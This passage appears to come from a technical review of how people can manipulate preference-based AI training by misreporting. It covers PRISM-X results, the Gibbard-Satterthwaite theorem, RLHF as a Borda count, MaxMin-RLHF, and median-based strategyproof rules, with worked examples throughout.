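The timing of a report can matter too. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a model that keeps learning from a user's replies. When a simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. This is useful for a person who changes their mind, but in a shared system it could let the latest participants undo what earlier ones asked for. By contrast, Qu and colleagues found that errors near the end did slightly less harm than errors near the beginning or middle.

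### What returning participants preferred in PRISM-X

Simulated users supplied the preferences in much of this work. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, instead went back to people whose preferences they already had. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset. Two years later, 530 of them returned to try four models:

- an unadapted Llama model;
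- a prompted model, which received a description of the participant;
- a pooled model, fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings;
- a personalised model, fine-tuned on the same ratings but with a small set of learned numbers for each participant.

Participants talked to all four side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times: on any subject, on something important to them, on something controversial and on their emotional wellbeing. They picked a favourite after the first reply, then rated each conversation and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, although no money changed hands.

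| Model | Favourite after first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with unadapted | Weekly price, compared with unadapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

Most of the benefit came from training on other people's ratings as well as one's own. Personalisation added about 1.5 points out of 100 over the pooled model, and participants were not significantly more likely to rank the personalised model first after a full conversation. Some of the advantage of both fine-tuned models came from their longer replies, which people tended to prefer.

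Participants barely noticed the personalisation. When they rated how likely each model was to know their preferences, the personalised model scored only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one. After the first reply, participants' favourite answer was also the one that felt most personalised to them in 79% of trials. They may have assumed that a reply they liked was written for them.

These results suggest that an honest participant loses little if a system like this uses pooled preferences instead of her own. They do not show that leverage is low, because Kirk and colleagues did not change anyone's ratings and retrain the model. Deliberately extreme ratings might move the personalised model much further than sincere ones did.

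Participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite in only 69% of trials. Sincere reports therefore vary a good deal, and a designer should compare the effect of a misreport with the effect of this ordinary inconsistency.

Simulated participants are a weak substitute for real ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the models. When it held its own conversations, it reproduced the overall order of the models but matched the real person's first choice only 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When it was given the person's actual conversations, the match rate was 40%. A designer could use simulations to compare schemes roughly, but would learn little from them about what a particular person would report, honestly or otherwise.

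None of these experiments gave participants a reason to misreport, and An and Du list strategic feedback among the field's open problems. The reported win rates measure how well the methods serve people who answer sincerely. The experiments did not measure how many people would misreport if they had to share the resulting system with others, how much those people would gain, or how accurate the predictions would remain.

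### A procedure for measuring leverage

A designer can measure leverage before anyone tries to exploit it. The basic test is to change one report, refit the scheme and record what happens on unseen questions:

1. Set aside questions that played no part in the adaptation. Include some that outsiders care about and some where the group is closely divided.
2. Fit the scheme to the original reports and record its behaviour on these questions. Repeat the fit without changing anything, to see how much the results vary by chance.
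3. Change one report. Try reversing it, moving it to the end of the scale and adding a duplicate.
4. Refit everything that depends on the reports, including any prior learned from participants.
5. Record the average change, the largest change and the number of decisions that flip.
6. Repeat this for every report, then for each participant's full set of reports, at several group sizes.

Wang and colleagues reversed all the selected comparisons at once and counted changes only among predictions that had been correct. This tests whether a model uses the labels at all. To measure how much influence one report has, a designer should change one report at a time and include every prediction, since a misreport can also make a wrong prediction worse.

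The sixth step matters because people usually control more than one answer. In the medicines example, switching one answer moves the prediction by 0.8 points, but a member who switches all five in the same direction moves it by 4 points. One person could decide the outcome wherever the predicted share is within 4 points of 50%. The number of such decisions is easier to interpret than an average change, and counting them would also identify the close votes that a member could still tip under a most-common-answer scheme.

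A participant with leverage does not necessarily gain by misreporting, because her report can move the system in a direction she dislikes. With few context examples, a designer can check almost completely whether she gains. Eight two-way comparisons allow only 256 sets of answers, so the designer can run them all and find the set that gives a participant with known preferences the best result on the unseen questions. If that set differs from her honest answers, her gain from misreporting is the utility she gets from it minus the utility she gets from answering honestly. For a group, the designer would repeat the search with different assumptions about what the other members report.

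Measuring how far a few reports move the system takes little compute when the scheme only uses them as context examples, since each trial is another run of the same model. If the scheme trains a reward model, retraining it for each of thousands of reports would take far too much compute. The designer could instead test a random sample of reports, plus those on rare topics, where one report is a larger share of the evidence. The tests should include the smallest group the scheme allows, because each report is likely to have the most influence there and some guarantees of honest reporting weaken when there are few reports.

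## What no adaptation rule can guarantee

When a system chooses between two answers by majority vote, nobody can gain by misreporting their preference. When there are three or more possible outcomes, almost every rule lets someone gain from a false report in some situation, and the exceptions have serious faults.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem covers any rule that takes a ranking of the options from each participant and picks exactly one winner, provided that:

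- at least three options can win, each under some set of reports;
- participants may hold and submit any ranking;
- chance plays no part.

Every such rule is either manipulable or dictatorial. A rule is manipulable if, in at least one situation, a participant gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. It is dictatorial if the same participant always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

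The first condition concerns only the options that can win, however many are on the ballot. If a scheme asks people to rank fifty draft replies but only ever chooses between a refusal and a direct answer, the theorem does not apply. The second condition fails when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, and in that case safe rules exist.

Switching from rankings to ratings or written statements does not help. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general theorem about game forms, which specify the possible actions and their outcomes but not the players' preferences. Unless a game form has a dictator or at most two outcomes, some participant can have preferences for which her best report depends on what the others report, which she has to guess.

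A common proof of the theorem starts from a rule for choosing among three options, all of which can win, where no one ever gains by lying. It then shows that the rule must have a dictator.

1. Suppose A wins, and one member then changes her ranking without moving anything from below A to above it. A must still win. If B won instead, there would be two possibilities. Either her first ranking puts B above A, so someone who truly held it would gain by submitting the second, or both rankings put A above B, so someone who truly held the second would gain by submitting the first.
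2. Start from any reports under which A wins and move A to the top of every ranking. By step 1 it still wins, so A wins whenever everyone ranks it first. Similar reasoning shows that an option cannot win if everyone ranks the same other option above it.
3. Let everyone rank A first, C second and B last, so that A wins. Now switch the members one at a time to B, A, C. By the end B wins, so at some point one member's switch changes the winner from A to B. Call her the pivot. Rows 1 and 2 of the table show the reports just before and just after she moves B above A.
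4. Rearrange the other rankings as in rows 3 to 5. B still wins in row 3, because nothing has risen above it. In row 4 the pivot has swapped A and B, which cannot make C win. If B won there, it would also have to win in row 1, so the winner is A. In row 5, C cannot win because the last changes only swap A and B below it, and B cannot win because everyone ranks C above it.
5. A therefore wins in row 5 even though everyone except the pivot ranks it last. Moving A up in their rankings cannot hurt it, so A wins whenever the pivot ranks it first.

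| Row | Members before the pivot | The pivot | Members after the pivot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

By the same argument, some member has this power over B, and some member has it over C. These members must all be the same person, because otherwise two of them could rank different options first, and both options would have to win.

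### Rules that use chance

Language models already choose their replies partly at random, so a designer might hope that randomness can remove the incentive to misreport. Gibbard (1977) worked out how far it can do so in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. He counts a participant as gaining from a false ranking if it gives her a higher expected utility than her true one, where expected utility is the sum of her utilities from the options, each weighted by its probability.

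He describes two strategyproof rules of this kind. One draws a ballot at random and picks its first choice. The other draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A third rule uses a coin toss to choose between these two rules.

Gibbard called these examples unattractive, then proved that no strategyproof rule is much better. When participants submit rankings without ties, every such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either uses only one participant's ranking or can only pick one of two fixed options.

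The rule that draws two options can reject an option that everyone ranks first. If that option is A, and the others are B and C, the rule draws B and C a third of the time, in which case A cannot win. If the designer requires that an option never win when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, the only strategyproof rules left for three or more options are lotteries over dictators, of which random dictatorship is the best-known case.

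Such lotteries are poor at finding compromises. Suppose half the group gets a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, the other half the reverse, and everyone gets 0.9 from C. Random dictatorship never picks C, because nobody ranks it first. It picks A or B with equal probability, which gives everyone an average utility of 0.5, though they would all prefer C for certain. Gibbard proved that any strategyproof rule that always avoids this kind of waste must have a single, permanent dictator.

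### Why pooled RLHF acts like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that reward models trained on pooled choices, without taking into account who made each one, rank answers in the same order as a Borda count.

The reason lies in how the fit works. If every pair of answers appears equally often, the best-fitting scores make the model's predicted wins for each answer match its actual wins:

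sum over b of P(a preferred to b) = sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

The left side is the share of comparisons that answer a actually wins against each other answer b, added up. The right side is the model's prediction, which rises with a's score. An answer with a higher score therefore has more predicted wins, and so must have had more actual wins. Counting wins against all the other answers is exactly what a Borda count does. (Developers usually add a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the order.)

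The earlier five-person Borda vote, with A and B swapped, shows how a misreport can change the scores. Three labelers rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and each labeler compares all three pairs. If everyone is honest, A wins by 8 points to 7, and its fitted score is about 0.41 above B's. If the two who prefer B rank A last, B wins by 7 points to 6, and its fitted score is about 0.31 above A's.

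The two labelers changed only their answers about A and C, claiming to prefer C. Three of the five direct comparisons between A and B still favour A, yet the fitted model predicts that people prefer B about 58% of the time. An auditor who looked only at those comparisons would find nothing wrong. If the other three labelers respond by ranking B last, A wins again with 6 points, and C, which everyone likes least, comes second with 5.

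The match with the Borda count is exact only under ideal conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and states that it requires developers to know how the population would judge every pair of answers, and each answer to be able to receive any score independently of the rest. In practice, reward models learn from a small sample of comparisons and have to score answers to many prompts with one function.

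Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. Each option was a number from 0 to 1, and all raters valued options below 0.8 at their own number. Half the raters valued options above 0.8 at twice their number and the rest valued them at zero, so these options had the highest average value. The fitted scores instead followed the Borda count, which places these options near the middle.

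They also proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited honest data. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off customers to say less about a grant for low-income students. The majority finds the information slightly unhelpful, and comparisons do not record how much the minority needs it. Asking people to rate how much they care would supply the missing information but also give them more room to exaggerate.

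Changing the training formula can fix other weaknesses of the Borda count. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a reweighted Bradley-Terry formula that meets a standard for handling near-duplicate answers. But no formula can make pooled training strategyproof if the training picks one answer without randomness, treats all labelers equally, and allows any ranking of three or more answers.

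### Protecting the worst-off rewards complaint

A scheme that pools everyone's reports can neglect a minority, as in the grant example. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes learning a separate reward model for each group, then training the language model to make the least satisfied group as well off as possible. It draws on the egalitarian rule in social choice, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is.

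This gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike an outcome. Suppose Ana values answer x at 0.6 and answer y at 0.4, while Ben values x at 0.3 and y at 0.7.

| Reports | Lowest reported utility from x | Lowest reported utility from y | Choice | Ana's true utility | Ben's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.3 | 0.4 | y | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Ana reports 0 for y | 0.3 | 0 | x | 0.6 | 0.3 |

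Ana gains 0.2 and Ben loses 0.4. The misreport also defeats the purpose of the rule, because the worse-off person now gets 0.3 instead of 0.4. Any report below 0.3 for y would work, so Ana does not need to claim that y is worthless to her. Ben could respond by reporting 0 for x, and the rule would then have no basis for choosing between the answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that max-min RLHF is not strategyproof. They reuse the two answers from their case of a labeler who cares only about sources, but the second labeler now gives equal weight to sources and plain language. If both labelers report honestly, the rule picks the balanced answer, which gives each of them 0.5. If the first labeler pretends to dislike plain language, the rule picks the other answer, and she gets 0.75 while the second labeler gets 0.375.

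### The cost of strategyproof training

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe how one labeler, by exaggerating about an irrelevant feature, can ruin the result of a scheme that maximises average utility. This can happen with any number of labelers, and an example with eleven shows why. Suppose each labeler can give the features of an answer a combined weight of at most 1. Ten labelers care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 0.1. The eleventh wants answers to mention a certain product.

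Answer A scores almost 1 on accuracy. Answer B scores almost 1 on rhyme, which nobody cares about, and only 0.01 on mentioning the product. With honest reports, A wins easily. But if the eleventh labeler falsely puts her full weight of 1 on rhyme, B's reported total can slightly exceed A's. She gains 0.01 and the others lose almost 1 in total, so social welfare falls by about 99%.

This depends on the honest labelers caring so little that one person can claim at least as much weight as all of them combined. If each of the ten had given accuracy a weight of 1, A would have won by about ten to one. The example is therefore a stronger argument against letting people claim very different strengths of preference than against averaging itself.

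Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, every strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible social welfare. With 5 labelers that is 20%, and with 1,000 it is 0.1%.

The proof turns a vote into a training problem. Each answer gets its own feature, so a labeler can hold any ranking of the answers, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem requires. Labelers value their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1, and everything else at close to 0. A training method that picks one of the answers works as a voting rule, and if the method is strategyproof, so is the rule.

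A method that does not use chance must then have a dictator or be limited to two answers. Suppose the first labeler is the dictator, and she ranks A first and B second while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method picks A, which only she values, although B would give all k labelers a utility of about 1. A method limited to two answers does even worse when everyone agrees that two other answers are best.

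The published argument has a gap for methods that use chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe strategyproof chance rules as lotteries over dictatorships and two-option rules. Gibbard's theorem allows more, because it does not require the one participant whose ranking counts to get her first choice. A rule could draw a labeler at random and toss a coin between her top two answers, and nobody would gain by lying. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, labelers have different favourites but share a second choice. The coin-toss rule picks that shared answer half the time, so it achieves at least half the possible welfare.

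Changing the example closes the gap. Each labeler now has 99 favourites that nobody else likes and ranks the shared answer 100th, at almost the same value. A strategyproof rule that treats all answers alike cannot give a labeler's 100th choice a better chance than any of her first 99, so when it draws a labeler, it picks the shared answer at most 1% of the time. Two-option rules add almost nothing if there are enough answers. Every other answer pleases at most one labeler, so with longer lists of favourites the result gets arbitrarily close to 1/k. The same limit applies to a rule that favours certain answers, because the example can be built from other answers.

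The bound means that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method does no better than one that pleases a single labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently, which makes their median-based algorithm approximately strategyproof.

### Comparing rules by degree

Nearly every rule is manipulable, so a designer needs to know how manipulable each one is. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure this by how many extra copies of her honest vote a participant would need to do at least as well as she could with her best lie. They call the largest number needed in any situation the rule's manipulation leverage.

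In the five-labeler example, suppose only one of B's supporters ranks A last. A and B then tie at 7 points each. If she had stayed honest and a sixth labeler with the same preferences had joined, A and B would also have tied, at 9 points each, so her lie had the same effect on the outcome as adding one honest supporter of B.

For a Borda count, the manipulation leverage is the number of options minus two, however many people vote. Under plurality, where the option with the most first choices wins, it is about half the number of voters. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, it is the number of voters minus one.

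| Rule | 4 options, 21 participants | 10 options, 1,001 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 | 8 |
| Plurality | 10 | 500 |
| Instant runoff | 20 | 1,000 |

An example from Berker and colleagues shows why it can take far more honest votes to replace a lie under instant runoff than under the Borda count. There are 101 voters and four options, and one voter's least favourite is about to win. By moving her third choice to the top of her ballot, she makes it win under both rules. Two extra honest votes would have achieved the same under the Borda count. Under instant runoff she would need 100 to be sure of doing as well, because her lie works by getting her second choice eliminated in the second round instead of her third choice.

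They also prove that if a rule treats voters equally and lets every option win under some reports, no guarantee that holds for every number of voters can be smaller than the Borda count's. This is somewhat reassuring for developers whose pooled training resembles a Borda count, but only when there are few options. With four drafts to choose from, such a scheme has a manipulation leverage of 2. But a language model can produce an enormous number of different replies, and if each counts as an option, the guarantee is very weak. Plurality has lower leverage than the Borda count once the number of options exceeds roughly half the number of voters.

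Other schemes need a full ranking of the answers instead of one winner. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that each participant wants the final ranking to agree with her own on as many pairs of options as possible. He shows that with four options and a number of participants divisible by 4, or with five or more options and an even number of participants, no strategyproof rule can both treat participants equally and rank one option above another whenever they all do.

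Lederer began the proof with a computer search through the possible rules for two small cases, then extended the result to larger ones. A proof-checking program verified the whole theorem. The conditions on the number of participants matter, because he found rules that meet all the requirements for four options with three or five participants. With three options, the Kemeny rule meets them all for any number of participants. It picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the submitted rankings, counted pair by pair.

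With four options, a participant can sometimes get a better result under the Kemeny rule by misreporting her ranking. In one of Lederer's examples, a participant whose true ranking is B, C, D, A swaps B and C on her ballot. The final ranking then disagrees with her true one on three of the six pairs of options instead of four.

Lederer also measures how many times better off a participant can be by lying, counting the pairs of options on which the final ranking agrees with the participant's true ranking. With ten options, the largest possible ratio is between 35 and 45 for the Kemeny rule and 8 for a rule that orders the options by the worst position anyone gives them. The Borda count does best on Berker and colleagues' measure, but its ratio has no limit, because an honest participant can end up with a ranking that contradicts their own on every pair, and any improvement on zero is infinitely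 large in proportion. A designer who cares about absolute gains should not reject the Borda count on this ground alone.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A rule counts as manipulable if a single participant could gain by misreporting in a single situation. The theorems do not show how often such situations occur, how much the participant gains, or whether she would recognise the opportunity.

In a large group, one person usually has little chance of changing the result by misreporting. Suppose 550 labelers rank the answers A, B, C and 450 rank them B, A, C, with two points for each first place and one for each second. A leads by 1,550 points to 1,450, and each B supporter who moves A to last place takes one point from it. One of them acting alone wouldn't change the winner, and it would take 101 to make B win. If they coordinated, any minority of more than a third could win this vote by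 all ranking A last, as long as the majority stayed honest.

Researchers have simulated elections and examined real ones to estimate how often manipulation is possible. Berker and colleagues, who reviewed this work, point out that the results depend on assumptions about voters' preferences, and that a common one, that every ranking is equally likely, is far from realistic. Other researchers have proved that finding the best lie can take an impractical amount of computation. But those proofs concern the hardest cases, and simple shortcuts often work well in practice.

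The loss from using a strategyproof rule may also be smaller than the 1/k bound suggests. That bound comes from a group where everyone would be almost perfectly happy with the same answer but nobody ranks it first. If 90 of 100 labelers instead share a favourite, random dictatorship picks it 90% of the time.

Real preferences may also have enough structure that the impossibility theorems don't apply. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides separate issues by separate votes. Labelers have no incentive to misreport under this rule when their wishes on one issue don't depend on the others. The Borda example doesn't have separate issues, because three answers compete for one place. Designers therefore need to check how people's preferences are structured before relying on an impossibility theorem or a way around it.

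Another approach is to accept that some lies will benefit the people who tell them, and try to keep the gains small in realistic cases. An and Du describe how researchers, mostly working on auctions, train a neural network as the rule and penalise it for the largest gain that a simulated participant can find by misreporting. The simulation may miss the best lie, so a rule that looks safe in training can fail against someone who searches harder. An and Du add that a rule that performs well on past data can fail badly when participants start adapting to it.

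## Choosing a rule under which honesty is safe

The impossibility theorems assume that people may rank the options in any order, but real preferences often follow a pattern. For example, someone who wants a fairly cautious chatbot will usually prefer a slightly less cautious one to one with no caution at all, and her view on medical answers may not depend on her view on jokes. Several rules make honesty safe only when preferences follow such patterns, and most of them sacrifice some social welfare even then.

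### The median

The five members who share a medical chatbot have ideal points of 5, 30, 35, 38 and 42 on a scale of caution from 0 to 100. If the median of their reports sets the chatbot's behaviour, the outcome is 35, and none of them can do better than report honestly. The proof is short and works for any odd number of participants with single-peaked preferences:

- Someone whose ideal point is the median already has her best outcome.
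- Someone whose ideal point is above the median changes nothing by raising her report. If she lowers it past the median, the outcome stays the same or falls, and a lower outcome is worse for her.
- The reverse holds for someone whose ideal point is below the median.

None of this depends on what the others report. The economist Hervé Moulin published the general result in 1980. As Puppe and Rollmann note, under the median rule honesty is the only strategy that is at least as good as every alternative in all situations.

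The median also protects against some coordinated lies. It rises only if at least one person who reported at or below it reports above it instead, and that person prefers the old outcome. So if everyone else is honest, no group can arrange a lie that benefits all its members. But a member can still move the median by using extra accounts. If the member at 42 submits her honest report from three accounts, the median of the seven reports is 38.

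With an even number of participants, the usual practice of taking the midpoint of the two middle reports can reward misreporting. If four people want 10, 30, 50 and 90, the midpoint is 40, but the person who wants 50 can get it by reporting 70. LeGrand and Cytron avoid this in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity* by choosing the value between the two middle reports that is closest to a number fixed in advance.

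The guarantee does not hold when preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose a member wants a firm referral to a doctor (90), would accept a direct answer (0), and dislikes a vague mixture (50) most. If the other two members of her group report 10 and 50, her honest report makes the median 50, her worst outcome. If she reports 0 instead, the median is 10, which she prefers.

The main drawback of the median is that it can ignore almost half the group. In an example from LeGrand and Cytron, five people vote 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The median is 0, as it would be if all five had voted 0, while the mean is 0.4.

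They also describe a rule that avoids this result without rewarding lies. It treats the reports as people's ideal points, calculates the exaggerated reports they would submit if the outcome were the mean of their reports, and averages those. Participants gain nothing by exaggerating, because the calculation already includes any exaggeration that would help them. With votes of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the outcome is 0.4.

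For the five chatbot members, this rule gives 38, the same result as when everyone plays the averaging game well, but members who know nothing about strategy are no longer at a disadvantage. Renault and Trannoy's shortcut takes the median of the members' reports and a set of fixed points. This explains why the rule is strategyproof, because the proof for the median still holds when numbers that nobody controls are added. The developer also receives honest reports, which can serve as context examples.

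| Rule | Outcome | Average distance from ideal points | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone honest | 30 | 10.0 | 172 |
| Mean, everyone strategic | 38 | 9.6 | 236 |
| Median | 35 | 9.0 | 197 |
| Median with fixed points | 38 | 9.6 | 236 |

A designer who expects strategic reports should compare the median with the mean of those reports, and here the median does better on both measures. It does worse on squared distance than the mean of honest reports would. The version of the median with fixed points is more useful when a large minority is at the far end of the scale.

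### When the quantities must add up

Participants sometimes divide a fixed total, such as 100 points of training weight split between accuracy, brevity and caution. With two categories the median still works, because the second gets whatever the first leaves over. With three, the medians can add up to more than the total. If three people propose (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), the median for each category is 50, and the medians add up to 150.

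An obvious repair is to scale the medians up or down until they add up to 100. Puppe and Rollmann call this the normalised median and show that it can reward a lie. In their example, five participants have these ideal divisions:

| Participant | Ideal division | Distance from ideal, all honest | Distance after participant 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20, 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 10, 65, 25 | 105 | 90 |
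| 3 | 10, 8, 82 | 14 | 44 |
| 4 | 70, 10, 20 | 115 | 100 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 85 | 20 | 50 |

Distance here is the sum of the differences in the three categories. If everyone is honest, the medians are 10, 10 and 60. They add up to 80, so the rule multiplies them by 1.25, and the outcome is (12.5, 12.5, 75). Participant 1 wants more for the first two categories and less for the third, so she reports (35, 35, 30). The first two medians don't move, but the third falls from 60 to 30, which cuts the total to 50. The rule then multiplies the medians by 2, and the outcome is (20, 20, 60), which is her ideal.

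The distances add up to 284 both before and after the lie. Participants 3 and 5 lose 30 points each, and the other three gain a combined 60. An auditor who looked only at the group's total would therefore see no harm.

Puppe and Rollmann prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if one participant's ideal division is the median in every category and people judge a division by its distance from their own ideal. A designer cannot promise in advance that the median condition will hold, because it depends on who takes part. Other ways of dividing a budget, including some that give each group a proportional share, keep honesty safe for people who judge divisions by this distance.

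A similar problem arises when a scheme takes the median answer to each context question and a predictor then extends those medians to other questions. The member who asked for referral on diet in order to get referral on medicines could still gain by doing so. Taking the median makes honest answers safe only if the system uses the median directly and participants don't care about its effect on anything else.

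### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to training on comparisons. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median of MLEs, works on the weights each labeler gives to the features of an answer. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable.

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each labeler's comparisons, to get one estimate of the weights per labeler.
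2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those choices. More comparisons give a narrower range.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's range and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination, to find all the medians that fit the data.
4. Score each way the system could behave by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
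5. Choose the behaviour with the highest score.

The fourth step is the pessimistic one. If the data do not show whether the median labeler likes or dislikes long answers, the algorithm tends to choose a medium length rather than risk a long or short one.

The guarantee depends on the system being able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others. With two features, the achievable combinations then form a rectangle. The best behaviour sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. Only the sign of each median matters, so the rule amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. A labeler who misstates the direction of her preference can only push the result away from what she wants.

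Features often trade off against each other, and a labeler can then gain by lying under the median rule, even when developers know every reported weight exactly. Suppose the system must choose between Answer A, which scores 1 on sources and 0 on plain language, and Answer B, which scores 0 on sources and 1 on plain language.

| | Weight on sources | Weight on plain language | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
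| Labeler 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Labeler 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Labeler 3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | B |
| Median, all honest | 0.5 | 0.45 | A |
| Median if Labeler 1 reports 0.2 for sources | 0.2 | 0.45 | B |

Labeler 1 gains 0.1 by understating how much she likes sources, and the three labelers' total utility falls from 1.6 to 1.45. If the system could have produced an answer with both plenty of sources and plain language, it would have done so whatever she reported, so she would have had no reason to lie.

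### What the bounds promise

Even when the assumption holds, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from a limited number of noisy choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from misreporting ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers, n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, and C is an unspecified constant. The coverage factor κ is large when a labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the system could behave. It depends on which pairs of answers the developers show, so they can lower it by choosing varied pairs, but labelers cannot influence it.

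Because n is under a square root, cutting each labeler's comparisons from 10,000 to 100 makes the bound ten times looser. With ten features, and leaving out the logarithm, the square root is about 0.03 for 10,000 comparisons, 0.3 for 100 and 1.1 for eight, the most that FSPO used. Eight comparisons are also too few to determine ten weights. The actual gain from misreporting may be far below the bound, but this result gives no useful guarantee for a scheme that adapts from a few examples.

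The incentive that remains is to exaggerate. A labeler who mildly likes long answers may worry that her range of plausible weights includes negative ones, and she can prevent this by choosing long answers more consistently than she honestly would. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeler's best strategy never reverses the direction of a preference, and that their limit on lost welfare still holds when labelers exaggerate in this way. That limit is

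welfare loss ≤ C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour, for the labeler whose data cover it worst. More labelers shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To keep the second term steady while doubling the number of labelers, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

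The first term relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of labelers grows. This holds if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. In the college chatbot example, better-off users slightly dislike hearing about a grant that others badly need. If 60 of 100 labelers give mentioning the grant a weight of −0.1 and 40 give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34, so mentioning it maximises social welfare. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm leaves the grant out, and it would still do so with more labelers in the same proportions. The bound on the gain from lying does not use this lemma, so a developer can rely on the algorithm more to discourage lies than to find the best behaviour for a group in which a minority cares much more than the majority.

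### Drawing one participant at random

Random dictatorship, which follows the report of one person drawn at random, makes honesty safe without any assumption about the shape of people's preferences. If the draw picks someone else, Ana's report has no effect. If it picks her, the system does what she reported, so she should report her true favourite.

Random dictatorship picks one of the k participants uniformly at random and uses that person's favourite answer. When no utility is negative, its expected total utility is at least 1/k of the highest possible total. To see why, let x be the answer with the highest total utility. Whoever is picked values their favourite at least as much as x, and everyone else gets at least zero. Each person has a 1/k chance of being picked, so the expected total is at least 1/k of the total from x. No strategyproof method can guarantee a larger share.

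This floor disappears when utilities can be negative. Suppose nine people mildly enjoy a chatbot's jokes about an illness, and a tenth person has the illness. Compared with a chatbot that makes such jokes half the time, always making them is worth 1 to each of the nine and −10 to the tenth person. Never making them is worth −1 to each of the nine and 10 to the tenth, which gives the best total, 1. Random dictatorship picks one of the nine 90% of the time and so allows the jokes, for an expected total of −0.8. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every random dictatorship can yield an arbitrarily small share of the available welfare.

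The result depends heavily on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every utility in the example changes nobody's preferences, but random dictatorship now gets 99.2 out of a possible 101, or 98%. A percentage of the best possible welfare is informative only if zero represents something meaningful, such as what people would get without the scheme.

Participants can gain by coordinating under this rule. Two people with opposite favourites would both benefit from agreeing to name a compromise that each values at 0.9. This agreement helps everyone who likes the compromise, but another pair might agree on something that outsiders hate. A participant can also gain by creating extra accounts, because each one adds another chance of being drawn.

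### Voting question by question

A system that answers thousands of questions does not have to follow one person on all of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to settle each question by a separate vote, starting from measurements of what a model does for people rather than from its internal settings.

For each question, the model chooses between two replies, and a list of numbers records how their features differ. The model's impact is

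average over questions of (chance of choosing the first reply − ½) × (features of the first reply − features of the second)

Suppose a chatbot faces two questions equally often. On the first, reply A is 2 units more cautious than reply B and 1 unit longer. On the second, A is just as cautious as B but 2 units longer. Compared with a model that tosses a coin between the replies, a model that always gives A on the first question and B on the second has an impact of 0.5 on caution and −0.25 on length. Someone who values a unit of caution at 1 and a unit of length at −1 gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 from this model and 0 from the coin toss.

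The impact space is the set of all impacts a model could have. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can match, exactly or arbitrarily closely, the impact of any set of separate decisions on the questions. This is less demanding than the assumption behind the pessimistic median. Caution and length may be tied together within a question, as in the first question above, as long as the system can decide different questions differently.

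The scheme uses a participant's reported weights to work out which reply she prefers on each question, and counts that as one vote. The designer can choose any rule for combining the votes, such as a majority or a two-thirds threshold, provided that an extra vote for a reply never makes that reply less likely to be chosen and that a unanimous vote decides the question. Each participant's utility is a sum over questions, and her vote on one question affects only that question's term. Voting for the reply she prefers is therefore best on every question, and she casts all of those votes by reporting her weights honestly.

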